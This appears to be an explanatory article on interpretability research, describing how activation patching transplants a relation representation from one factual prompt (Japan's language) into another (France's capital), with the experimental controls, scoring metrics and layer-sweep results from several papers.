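# Transplanting relation representations between factual prompts in language models

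## How a model answers a factual prompt and what a transplant changes

In a relation transplant, a researcher runs a language model on one factual prompt, such as "The language of Japan is", saves part of its internal state, and writes that part into a run on another prompt, such as "The capital of France is". The word the model then produces is evidence about what the saved part does. The model has learned many facts about France, and something in the computation makes it output the capital instead of the language or the currency. Transplants are a way to find what does this and to check whether it can be moved to another prompt without also transferring the subject, Japan. The method requires overwriting numbers in the middle of a computation, so researchers use models whose weights are public.

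Researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Whyte and Xu, 2024) gives the example (France, the capital of, Paris). A factual prompt supplies the subject $s$ it asks about and the relation $r$, which is the property it asks for, and the model has to supply the object $o$ as the answer. The triple (France, language-of, French) shares its subject with the capital fact, and (Japan, capital-of, Tokyo) shares its relation. Transplant tests move representations between prompts for related facts like these. Some papers use "entity" for the subject and "attribute" for the object.

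### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The models in question are mostly decoder-only transformers. Such a model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The capital of France is" makes five of them if each word counts as one. The model turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace a vector. It adds to it:

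$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The layer's attention heads compute $a_i^{\ell}$ using the vectors at position $i$ and every earlier position. The MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time, computes $m_i^{\ell}$. After the last layer $L$, the model converts the vector at the last token, $h_n^L$, into a probability for every possible next token.

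Attention is therefore the only route between positions, and it carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Only the state at the last token, "is", can draw on the whole prompt. Wang and colleagues say they focus on the last token for this reason, and most transplant tests also focus on it. The final-token state is the residual-stream vector at that position after a given layer.

### From "France" to "Paris"

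Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave the standard description of how a model gets from prompt to answer in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly and about as many for GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion), then disabled parts of the computation and measured the effect on the answer. Their main tool, attention knockout, zeroes the attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens over a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. If the probability of the right answer falls sharply, the last token was receiving information needed for the answer from those earlier tokens at those layers. They used these results and some related interventions to build a three-step account.

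**Subject enrichment** takes place in the early layers, where the state at "France" gains information associated with France, mostly from the MLPs. Geva and colleagues projected the state at the last subject token onto the vocabulary, as though it were the model's final output, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the subject Sukarno, GPT-2's list included Indonesia, Jakarta and Palace. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens were among words the researchers had drawn from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive MLP sublayers early in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. On this account, the state at "France" holds Paris, French and much else, although only one of them answers the prompt.

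In relation propagation, the last token takes up information from the words around the subject, here "The capital of". Blocking attention to the non-subject tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%, and it did so in earlier layers than those where blocking attention to the subject had the largest effect. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) reports a compatible result from experiments that added noise to the relation words in prompts for the same 48-layer GPT-2. The strongest effects appeared from early to middle-late layers at the last relation token, which was also the last token of the prompt.

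**Attribute extraction.** In the middle and upper layers, the last token attends to "France", and attention heads extract the requested attribute. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in these layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention sublayer added a vector to the last position whose top vocabulary token was the final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP sublayers. The heads do more than copy the top-ranked token from the subject state, because the answer's average rank in that state was about 1,000th before a head raised it to first. In 30.2% of these events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights encode the mapping from subject to answer.

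They describe the final-token state just before extraction as a relation query to the subject state. If this is right, it should be possible to replace the query without changing the subject state for France.

This account dates from 2023 and is based on two English-language models, and parts of it have held up better than others. Geva and colleagues warn that projecting a middle-layer state onto the vocabulary only approximates what the state encodes, and that knockout misses information that crossed in earlier layers. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, repeated the analysis on three multilingual models, XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5. Subject information again reached the last token late. But in EuroLLM and mT5, information from the other tokens peaked once in the early layers and again in the later ones, so it did not strictly come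 first. MLPs also did a good share of the extraction in XGLM and EuroLLM. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), another study of multilingual recall with the same knockout method, places both the subject and the relation in layers 10 to 20, with no clear order between them. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) attributes recall to several mechanisms whose contributions add together.

None of this overturns the idea that the last token gathers the relation and applies it to the subject, but it does cast doubt on when this happens. The timing matters because a transplant needs a range of layers where the last token holds the relation but not yet the subject or the answer. Knockout is poorly suited to finding that range, since it measures the flow of information between positions without identifying what the information is. Fierro and colleagues concluded that knockout alone could not determine the path of the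 relation information, and turned to patching.

### Patching the final token

Patching means overwriting an activation in one run of a model with the value it had in a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the same technique goes by several other names, among them interchange intervention and causal tracing. It involves a donor prompt $x_d$, which provides the state, and a receiver prompt $x_r$, which gets it and whose answer the researcher reads. Let $n$ stand for the last position of whichever prompt is running. The procedure is then:

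1. Run the model on $x_d$ and save the final-token state after layer $\ell$, written $h_n^{\ell}(x_d)$.
2. Run the model on $x_r$ without interference, to have its normal answer for comparison.
3. Run the model on $x_r$ again up to layer $\ell$, set $h_n^{\ell}(x_r) \leftarrow h_n^{\ell}(x_d)$, and let the remaining layers finish the computation.

*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) writes the model's output on the receiver, given the replacement, as $\mathcal{M}(x_r \mid h_n^{\ell} \leftarrow h_n^{\ell}(x_d))$.

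The next layer's attention at the last position now works on a hybrid input:

$$a_n^{\ell+1} = \mathrm{Attn}\big(h_1^{\ell}(x_r),\ \dots,\ h_{n-1}^{\ell}(x_r),\ h_n^{\ell}(x_d)\big)$$

The patch changes only the state at the last position. Earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the states before the last position remain those of the receiver in every layer. With "The capital of France is" as receiver, the state at "France" is the same as it would be without the patch. From layer $\ell+1$ upwards, the state at the last position combines information from both prompts, because the attention heads keep adding information from the receiver's tokens to the donor state.

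Only patches at intermediate layers can be informative, because the results at either end of the stack are predictable. Before the first layer, the final-token state is little more than the embedding of the word "is". If both prompts end in "is", the patch replaces this vector with a nearly identical one and the answer stays "Paris". After the last layer, the prediction depends entirely on the patched state, so the model gives the donor's answer whatever the receiver was.

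Patching at middle layers has two complications. The patch copies all the information accumulated at the donor's last token by layer $\ell$, which may include the donor's subject or even its answer. It also overwrites the information accumulated at the receiver's last token, but it does not delete the receiver's words. "Capital" is still at position two, so heads in later layers can attend to it again and restore some of the original request.

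Setting the final-token state to zero is a cruder experiment than a transplant, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain why it reveals less. A state holds many pieces of information at once (that the text is English, that it states a fact, that it concerns a location), and zeroing removes them all. With two well-matched prompts, a researcher can vary one piece and hold the rest constant. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of". Patching between these two prompts locates the part of the model that determines which attribute of the Colosseum the model outputs.

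### Why a probe does not answer the question

An easier way to look for a relation in the final-token state is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the state as input and predicts the relation. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained probes on the contributions of individual attention heads at the position just before the answer, in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on five examples of each of five relations, the best probes picked the right relation about 91% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

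That result shows that a probe can read the relation from the model's states, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) explains that a probe can only establish a correlation, because researchers train it after the model, on frozen states, and nothing in its training refers to the model's own predictions. Belinkov cites an experiment in which every example in a model's training data had the same value for some linguistic property. The property was therefore useless for the model's task, yet a probe could still learn to predict it from the model's states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a state may carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. For example, a trace of the word "language" in the final-token state would be enough for a probe to answer "language-of", even if the model selected the answer by some other means.

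*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem by testing whether the features that matter to a truth probe also affect the model's answers. The model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, was instructed to answer falsely. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal state into thousands of separate features, and removed different groups of features to see how often the model's True/False answer flipped. Removing features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's output flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The difference between the shared and probe-only features was smaller when the comparison was repeated over five resamples of the data (10.5% against 5.9%). The probe-only features therefore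 had some effect on the model's answers, but they shifted the probe's reading far more than the shared features did.

A state can affect a model's prediction even when a probe performs poorly on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in vision models that count objects. Patching certain middle-layer states flipped the prediction, although the probe recovered little from them. The paper also found final-layer states from which the probe could read the count accurately, but patching them no longer affected the prediction.

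Patching avoids the problem because it changes the state and then measures the effect on the model's output. If the output follows the donor's relation, something in the transplanted vector was enough to redirect the answer. As Heimersheim and Nanda stress, this conclusion covers only the difference between the two prompts. A null result is harder to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That doesn't necessarily follow for the last token, because its state may have carried the donor's relation but been overridden when later heads attended to "capital" again.

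*Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Wang and Xu, 2025) treats recall as a function call, in which the relation is the function, the subject is its argument and the object is the value it returns. In these terms, a successful transplant replaces the function and keeps the argument. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tests this by taking the final-token state from a donor prompt, "The language of Japan is", and writing it into a receiver prompt, "The capital of France is". An output of "Paris" would mean that the receiver's relation was still in effect, and "Japanese" would mean that the donor's whole answer was transferred. If the model outputs "French", which answers neither prompt, the state carried a relation code that makes the model retrieve one attribute of a subject and not another, and that works on a subject it did not come from.

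## Choosing the two prompts, the scoring and the controls

From here on, the donor prompt is "The official language of Japan is" and the receiver prompt is "The capital of France is". Both follow templates from Agarwal. The two relations and two subjects combine into four facts, each with a different answer, so the word the patched model produces shows which relation and which subject determined its answer.

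| Output | Fact it answers | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | capital of France | Nothing moved, or nothing with a lasting effect |
| French | language of France | Relation transfer |
| Japanese | language of Japan | Answer copying |
| Tokyo | capital of Japan | Only the subject moved |
| Anything else | none of the four | Disruption |

Two of these rows are ambiguous. "Paris" could mean that the donor state lacked a relation code or that later layers overrode it. "Japanese" could mean that the donor state already held the finished answer, or that it held both the relation and the subject, from which later layers computed the answer. Wang and colleagues give the second explanation for "Japanese", but either would produce the same output.

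The last row is worth splitting when there are enough cases. "German" is a language, but not that of either country, so the patch may have transferred the relation and the model then retrieved the wrong language. An output of "the" more likely means that the patch broke the computation.

Some published tests omit one or more of the four facts. Variengien and Winsor measure the equivalents of Paris, French and Japanese but not Tokyo, and Wang and colleagues track only those of French and Japanese. If the donor state carries "Japan" and the model recovers "capital" from the receiver's words, the subject has leaked and the answer would be Tokyo, but a test without a Tokyo category shows only that the transfer failed.

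### Why the subjects must differ

To distinguish relation transfer from answer copying, the donor and receiver prompts need different subjects. Write $r(s)$ for the answer to relation $r$ about subject $s$, with subscripts $d$ for the donor and $r$ for the receiver. Relation transfer produces $r_d(s_r)$ and answer copying produces $r_d(s_d)$, which are identical when $s_d = s_r$. For example, if both prompts are about France and the donor is "The official language of France is", both outcomes are "French". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploratory work, and their example of the Colosseum's city and country varies only the relation, so it has this problem if used to test for relation transfer.

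Using the same subject in both prompts is a serious confound, because even a patch after the last layer, which can only return the donor's answer, would score as perfect relation transfer. Agarwal's first experiment has this design, with language-of-France as donor and capital-of-France as receiver. To address this, Agarwal adds a run in which the donor prompt is about Japan instead. Fierro and colleagues also have a condition with different relations and the same subject, which on its own would have the same problem.

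Pairs that share a relation have the opposite problem. If the donor prompt is about the capital of Japan and the receiver prompt is about the capital of France, an output of "Tokyo" could mean that the transplant moved the subject or that it moved the whole answer.

The donor's relation must also give different answers for the two subjects, $r_d(s_r) \neq r_d(s_d)$, which is easy to check before running anything. If the donor prompt is about the language of Austria and the receiver prompt is about Germany, the subjects differ, but "German" is both the transfer answer and the copied answer. The same thing happens with the sport of two basketball players or the color of two white foods.

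### Requirements on the facts

The model has to know the facts involved, most importantly the official language of France, which is easy to forget because it appears in neither prompt. Relation transfer requires the model to produce that language, so if it cannot complete "The official language of France is" by itself, a failed transplant is not evidence about the donor state. The model's ordinary answers to the donor and receiver prompts also need checking, since "Japanese" and "Paris" are the right words to look for only if the model normally gives them.

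For this reason, Wang and colleagues kept a fact only if the model's next token after "Given <subject>, the <relation> of this one is" was the right object. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this left 230 of 253 country–capital facts, but only 67 of 298 company–CEO facts and 8 of 44 Pokémon evolutions. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, 25 of the 44 Pokémon evolutions passed. In 2023, Variengien and Winsor applied a coarser filter, dropping any combination of model and task on which the model's accuracy was 70% or lower, so the model may get some of the remaining prompts wrong.

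Filtering is necessary, but a transfer rate of 90% after filtering covers only facts the model could already complete correctly in that wording. For company–CEO facts, this is less than a quarter of the original list, and the remaining companies are probably the better-known ones. The rate does not measure transfer for facts the model has only partly learned, where the relation code might be intact and the attribute missing. Filtering also makes models harder to compare, since each ends up with its own list. Heimersheim and Nanda note more generally that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts tested.

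Every relation should also apply to every subject. Variengien and Winsor call a dataset with this property "decomposable" and check for it automatically in ORION, their collection of retrieval tasks. Countries work well as subjects because they all have capitals and languages. The transfer has no sensible answer if the donor prompt is about the past tense of "walk" and the receiver prompt is about France.

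Wang and colleagues were less strict about the receiver's relation, arguing that the choice does not matter because the donor's relation will override it. Their receivers include "Given banana, the height of this food is" and a prompt asking for the hobby of the singer Robert Plant. The transfer answers, yellow and Led Zeppelin, are well defined, but the receivers' own answers are not, which conflicts with the paper's stated requirement that the model can complete both prompts. Without a clear original answer, like "Paris" for the capital of France, a researcher cannot score a result as "no transfer". Such receivers may also be an easier test than the France prompt, because the donor's relation has no strong answer to displace.

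The answers must differ in their first token, since most tests score only the next token. San José and San Salvador are different capitals, but a tokenizer that splits off "San" gives both the same first token. Each question should also have a single right answer. Switzerland has four official languages, so a model that outputs "French" when the listed answer is "German" is still correct.

Finally, donor and receiver subjects should not overlap. For each relation, Wang and colleagues took 11 subjects, used one in the donor prompt and paired the other 10 with arbitrary different relations to make the receiver prompts. They then repeated this with a different subject in the donor prompt. The repetition matters because an unusual donor state would affect all 10 receivers, so their results are not independent. Variengien and Winsor instead drew both prompts at random from each task's dataset.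 Some of those pairs would contain the same request twice, in which case the answer expected after a transfer is the same as the receiver's original answer.

### Comparing the scores

A transformer's raw score for each possible next token is its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The common ways of scoring a transplant all start from these numbers:

- **Top-1 accuracy** is the share of pairs for which the transfer answer is the most probable token.
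- **Reciprocal rank** is 1 divided by that answer's position in the list of tokens ordered by probability.
- **Normalised probability** divides the answer's probability after patching by the mean probability the model gives to correct answers without patching.
- **Logit difference** subtracts the logit of one answer from that of another. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities: $\ln\big(P(\text{French})/P(\text{Paris})\big)$.

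The numbers below are invented. They are for one unpatched run of the receiver and three runs with different patches, in a model that gives correct answers an average probability of 0.80.

| Run (invented) | P(Paris) | P(French) | P(Japanese) | Top-1 | Reciprocal rank of French | Normalised P(French) | Logit difference, French − Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 | 1/5 | 0.01 | −4.5 |
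| Patch A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.38 | −0.5 |
| Patch B | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | +0.1 |
| Patch C | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 | 1/40 | 0.005 | 0.0 |

Top-1 accuracy changes only between A and B, where French rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and overtakes Paris. It does not register the much larger change from no patch to A, in which French goes from about one-ninetieth as likely as Paris to more than half as likely. Reciprocal rank reflects some of this change but still jumps from 1/2 to 1 when French overtakes Paris. Its average can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 may come from answers that are always second or from answers that are first half the time and ranked very low otherwise.

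Patch C shows how logit difference can fail. The patch ruins the prediction and leaves none of the candidate answers likely, yet its logit difference is 4.5 higher than in the unpatched run and also higher than in A. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that damages the model indiscriminately will improve the logit difference by lowering the logit of the answer that was dominant before. The separate probabilities reveal this problem, as does a second logit difference, French minus Japanese, which is 1.8 for A and 0 for C. This second difference is useful in any case because it measures transfer against copying.

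Normalised probability puts the four runs in a sensible order, but it does not change linearly with the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. A plot of probability by layer may therefore show a sudden jump where the underlying change was gradual.

When the measures disagree, they trust logit difference most, but they recommend computing several, since this takes almost no compute compared with running the model. They also distinguish exploring from confirming. A continuous score is better for finding the layers where patching has an effect. Top-1 accuracy is reasonable for confirming that the patched model gives France's language, because that claim is about what the model answers, but it is better to report the share of pairs in each row of the outcome table.

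Variengien and Winsor also normalise accuracy, setting 0 at the accuracy of answering a random request about the receiver's text and 1 at the model's ordinary accuracy:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy after patching} - \text{guessing accuracy}}{\text{ordinary accuracy} - \text{guessing accuracy}}$$

The formula corrects for random pairs that contain the same request twice. If a task has four equally common requests, a patch with no effect will still match the transfer answer about a quarter of the time, and the formula subtracts that quarter. The normalised probability has no such correction. Both scores can exceed 1 if the patched model does better than the unpatched one.

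### The controls

The simplest control is the **self-patch**, which saves the receiver's own final-token state and writes it back at the same layer. The output should not change. If "Paris" turns into something else, the code is saving or writing the wrong vector, perhaps at the wrong position or layer. In Agarwal's self-patches, the answer stayed the same at least 99.2% of the time.

The **random-vector patch** overwrites the final-token state with random numbers to rule out the possibility that any disturbance would produce the transfer answer. This is a real concern for this pair. Wang and colleagues took Mistral's final-token state at layer 27 for an unpatched prompt about the capital of France and converted it directly into vocabulary scores. The top tokens were "Paris", "France" and "French", in that order. A patch that only suppressed "Paris" might therefore leave "French" near the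 top without transferring any relation.

The random vector should be about as long as the states it replaces. Later layers add to the residual stream, and their additions can outweigh a much shorter vector or have little effect on a much longer one. Even at the right length, a random vector is unlike anything the model normally computes. If inserting it stops the model from answering "Paris", that shows the model needed the original state, but not that a donor state could redirect the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a state can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient to produce it, or sufficient without being necessary.

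A state from an unrelated donor prompt, such as "The past tense of walk is", is a better comparison because it comes from a real prompt. It should not produce "French". If it does, the transfer answer does not depend on the donor prompt having a language as its answer. An output of "walked" is unsurprising when the patch is in a late layer. Agarwal found this pattern in all four models tested. Unrelated donors often overwrote the answer in late layers but almost never transferred the relation.

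The **wrong-subject donor** control keeps the donor's relation but changes its subject, so that language-of-Japan replaces language-of-France. It rules out answer copying as the explanation for "French". A test that starts from shared-subject pairs needs a separate run for this control, but the pair used here already has different subjects, so the main test includes it. The control can be extended by varying the donor and the receiver. Donors about Japan, Brazil and Egypt should all produce "French" when the receiver is about France, and one donor about Japan should produce "Italian" for Italy and "Polish" for Poland. The second check is needed because a state that made the model say "French" for every country would pass the first.

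Two further runs take little compute. The first gives the model "The official language of France is" with no patch, which shows how well it combines this relation and subject in an ordinary prompt. Variengien and Winsor built prompts of this kind in a case study to check whether a patched model retrieves the answer the same way as an unpatched one. The second run swaps donor and receiver, so that the capital-of-France state goes into the prompt about Japan's language. "Tokyo" then indicates relation transfer, and "Paris" indicates answer copying. Success in both directions makes it less likely that the result depends on something peculiar to language names.

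### Why not replace every position?

If the final-token state may not carry enough, replacing the states at all positions looks like a stronger version of the experiment. In fact it tests nothing about relations. Once the model has reached layer $\ell$, the rest of the computation depends only on the states at that layer:

$$P(\text{next token}) = F_\ell\big(h_1^{\ell}, h_2^{\ell}, \dots, h_n^{\ell}\big)$$

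Here $F_\ell$ stands for all the layers above $\ell$. If every $h_i^{\ell}$ comes from the donor, the input to $F_\ell$ contains nothing from the receiver, so the output must be the donor's.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, ran this experiment on the 30-layer SmolLM2-135M. The donor was "What is the capital of Australia?" and the receiver was "What language is spoken in France?" Whichever layer was patched, the model answered "Canberra" and gave every token exactly the same probability as in the donor run. This result is relevant to the question they were testing, which was whether the residual stream contains everything the model needs to continue. It is not evidence that the model stores "capital-of" in a movable form, because the patch could not have produced "French" or "Paris". An all-position patch is still useful for checking code, since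 it should return the donor's answer exactly, just as a self-patch should return the receiver's.

Wang and colleagues overwrite the last token's states in every layer up to a chosen one, whereas Agarwal overwrites a single layer, as do Variengien and Winsor. By the same equation, the two procedures are equivalent for the first answer token. Earlier positions cannot attend to the last one, and the overwrite in the chosen layer replaces any effect the lower-layer overwrites had at the last position. The results can differ only if the model generates more tokens, because those can also attend to the last prompt token in the lower layers.

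### The papers' labels

The papers use different names for the two prompts, and some of the names conflict.

| Work | Donor | Receiver | Labels for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | reference | source | target object $o_3$ (relation transfer), reference object $o_1$ (answer copying) |
| Variengien and Winsor | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $R_1(C_2)$ (relation transfer), $R_1(C_1)$ (answer copying), $R_2(C_2)$ (receiver's own answer) |
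| Fierro and colleagues | patch | context | subscripts $p$ and $c$, so $\mathcal{L}_p(o_c)$ is the receiver's object in the donor's language |
| Agarwal | donor | receiver | relation wins (relation transfer), entity wins (answer copying), original retained |
| Heimersheim and Nanda | source | destination | none specific to relations |
| *PatchLens* | source | target | none specific to relations |

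"Source" is the most confusing of these terms, because it means the receiver in Wang and colleagues' paper and the donor in the last two works. "Target" means the receiver prompt in *PatchLens* and the hoped-for answer in Wang and colleagues' paper. Fierro and colleagues use "context" for the receiver prompt, while Variengien and Winsor use it for the text that a request is about, which serves as the subject. Agarwal's "entity wins" means "Japanese", but it is easy to misread as "Tokyo", the case where only the subject moved.

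Variengien and Winsor's paper also swaps two labels in its definitions. It labels the range of early layers where patching changes nothing $R_1(C_1)$, which is the donor's answer, and the range of late layers where the donor's answer takes over $R_2(C_2)$. The paper's description of its results uses the correct labels.

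## Replacing the final-token state at each layer

The remaining choice is which layer to patch. The patch has to come after the donor state holds "official language of" but before it holds "Japan" or "Japanese". Researchers can't work out that range from the prompts, so they patch at every layer in turn and record the model's answers. This is a layer sweep, and the layers where it produces relation transfer form the transfer window. Wang and colleagues in 2024, and Agarwal in a 2026 workshop paper, ran sweeps that directly test whether a final-token state can carry a relation to a different subject.

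### Running the sweep

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) writes out the procedure for one layer, in a study of addition. It keeps only the pairs in which the unpatched model answers both prompts correctly, overwrites the last-token state, runs the layers above it normally and decodes one token. A sweep for relations repeats this at every layer:

1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save the final-token state after each layer.
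2. Run it on the receiver prompt and save the answer, along with the keys and values, which are the vectors that attention heads read from each position.
3. For each layer $\ell$, write the donor's state after layer $\ell$ into the receiver run, compute the remaining layers and note the most probable next token.
4. Do this for all pairs. For each layer, count the share of pairs that gave the equivalent of "Paris", "French", "Japanese", "Tokyo" or something else.
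5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the control patches.

The shares in step 4 should use all pairs as the denominator, including those where the patch broke the output. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* similarly counts unparseable outputs as failures.

A model with 32 layers needs 32 patched runs per pair, but each run takes little compute. The patch changes nothing before the last position, so each run can reuse the saved keys and values for the earlier positions and recompute only the last position, from layer $\ell+1$ upwards.

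The two ends of the sweep are a free test of the code, because the answer must be "Paris" before the first layer and "Japanese" after the last. (Some older models, such as GPT-2, also add position information to the embedding, so prompts of different lengths differ slightly even before the first layer.)

The same layer number can refer to different states in different papers. Some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1, and "the state at layer 9" can mean the layer's input or its output. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes the same vector both as the output of one layer and as the input of the next. Wang and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 31 in one experiment and from 1 to 32 in another.

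A patch at layer 14 can transfer the relation even if earlier layers computed it, because the residual stream is a running sum that includes the outputs of all lower layers. *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (2025) notes that this limit applies to patching in general, since overwriting an activation also overwrites all the upstream information that flowed into it. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports the same limit in a sweep of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which suggested that a switch was complete after layer 16 but could not show that attention in layers 13 to 16 had brought the information in.

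### Patching one layer or every layer up to it

Wang and colleagues' cumulative patch covers every layer up to a variable end layer, but for the first generated token it must give exactly the same result as Agarwal's single-layer patch.

To see why, consider a position $i$ before the last one. Its state after layer $k$ depends only on states at the same position and earlier ones:

$$h_i^{k} = f_k\big(h_1^{k-1}, \dots, h_i^{k-1}\big), \qquad i < n$$

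Position $n$ does not appear on the right-hand side. The embeddings before position $n$ are the receiver's, so the states after layer 1 are too, and by repeating the argument so are the states after every later layer. This holds for both kinds of patch. At position $n$, both patches set the state after layer $\ell$ to $h_n^{\ell}(x_d)$. After layer $\ell$, the full set of states is therefore the same in both runs:

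$$\big(h_1^{\ell}(x_r),\ \dots,\ h_{n-1}^{\ell}(x_r),\ h_n^{\ell}(x_d)\big)$$

The layers above $\ell$ receive identical inputs, so they produce identical probabilities for the next token. Any difference between the two papers' results must have another cause.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, use a similar induction to show that another kind of patch is uninformative. They compare two prompts that give a model labelled examples and differ only in the label tokens. If they replace the keys and values at those tokens in every layer with those from the other prompt, the model's answer changes exactly as if they had swapped the labels in the text. They prove that this would happen in any transformer, including one with random weights, so the result only tests whether the code is correct.

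The same problem arises with relations. "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is" differ in one word, so replacing the keys and values at that word in every layer must produce the other prompt's answer. This result is not evidence that the word's position stores the relation in a form that can be moved to other prompts. Transplanting from a prompt about Japan's language to one about France's capital avoids the problem, because the prompts also differ at positions that the patch leaves unchanged.

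The single-layer and cumulative patches are equivalent only for the first generated token. Suppose the transfer answer is "Led Zeppelin" and the patched model has produced "Led". This new token is at position $n+1$ and attends to position $n$ in every layer. In layers above $\ell$, the states at position $n$ are the same under both patches. In layers up to $\ell$, they are the receiver's own after a single-layer patch but the donor's after a cumulative one, so the second generated token can differ.

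Scoring only the first token avoids this problem. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, score whole answers, generating up to six tokens. Anyone who scores whole answers needs to report which lower-layer states the patch covered and whether it stayed active during generation. It is easy to leave the patch active by accident, because code that overwrites "the last position" will also overwrite each new token's state if it keeps running during generation.

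### The noise experiment behind the first sweep

Wang and colleagues had a reason to expect a transfer window before they transplanted anything. They had run a causal mediation analysis, which damages part of the prompt and then repairs one internal state to see whether the right answer returns. For "Given France, the capital of this country is", it works as follows:

1. Run the prompt normally and save every state.
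2. Run it again with random noise added to the embedding of "France", which lowers the probability of "Paris".
3. Keep the noise, restore one state to its saved value and measure how far the probability recovers.

The recovery is that state's mediating effect. With $s^*$ for a subject under noise and $P_o$ for the probability of the right object, it is

$$\mathrm{ME}(s) = P_o^{\text{restore}}(s^*, r) - P_o(s^*, r)$$

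and the effect for relations, $\mathrm{ME}(r)$, comes from the same procedure with noise on the relation words. The researchers applied this to a dataset of about 3,500 subject–object pairs from 22 relations.

In Mistral-7B-Instruct, restoring the last token's state at any layer from 0 to 3 had no effect. From layers 4 to 15, it helped when the relation words were noisy but not when the subject was. From layer 16 on, it helped in both cases. Llama-2-7B-Chat showed the same three stages, except that the relation-only stage started at layer 9. The stages were less distinct in prompts that put the relation before the subject, and grammatical relations such as the past tense did not follow the pattern.

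Restoring a state is a patch with the undamaged version of the same prompt as the donor, so $\mathrm{ME}(r)$ has the shared-subject problem. When the relation words are noisy, a restored state that already contains "Paris" would bring back the answer just as well as one that contains only "capital of". The noisy-subject runs separate these cases. A state containing "Paris" or "France" should help recover the answer in those runs too, but restoring states between layers 4 and 15 did not help. The case for a relation-only stage therefore depends on a lack of average recovery across many facts, which could hide a weak trace of the subject or a few facts that behave differently.

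The vocabulary scores that Wang and colleagues computed from Mistral's final-token states show signs of such differences. For the capital of France, the top tokens at layer 2 were unrelated fragments, and "city" and "cities" appeared at layers 7 and 16. The researchers take this to mean that the states at those two later layers encode only the relation. But for the color of a banana, the top token at layer 16 was already "yellow". That might be only a common guess for a color, or the state might already have encoded the answer. For the baseball player Roberto Clemente's sport, the top tokens at layer 16 still included "football" and "basketball", which fits the relation-only interpretation better.

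### Results of the sliding-pointer transplant

The transplant asks whether the state works with a different subject, which the noise experiment could not test. Wang and colleagues ran it for ten relations. If each relation's 11 subjects all took a turn as donor, that makes 110 pairs per relation. For each pointer position, they recorded the ranks of the transfer answer and the copied answer, then averaged the accuracy over four ranges of layers. In layers 1 to 4 both accuracies were zero for every relation, and in layers 5 to 8 copying was still zero. The other averages were:

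| Relation | Transfer, layers 5–8 | Transfer, 9–17 | Copying, 9–17 | Transfer, 18–32 | Copying, 18–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country–capital | 7.5% | 88.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 94.1% |
| Food–color | 5.0% | 84.7% | 5.9% | 2.4% | 93.3% |
| Country–language | 4.8% | 85.5% | 4.1% | 2.6% | 97.5% |
| Athlete–sport | 5.6% | 82.3% | 2.9% | 5.3% | 88.3% |
| Person–religion | 4.4% | 88.3% | 5.1% | 3.5% | 87.3% |
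| Product–company | 8.3% | 82.3% | 8.5% | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Singer–band | 6.5% | 86.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 93.3% |
| Food–country | 7.4% | 85.6% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 95.6% |
| Person–instrument | 2.1% | 87.5% | 4.8% | 5.6% | 93.3% |
| Country–currency | 5.0% | 91.3% | 4.1% | 6.3% | 95.3% |

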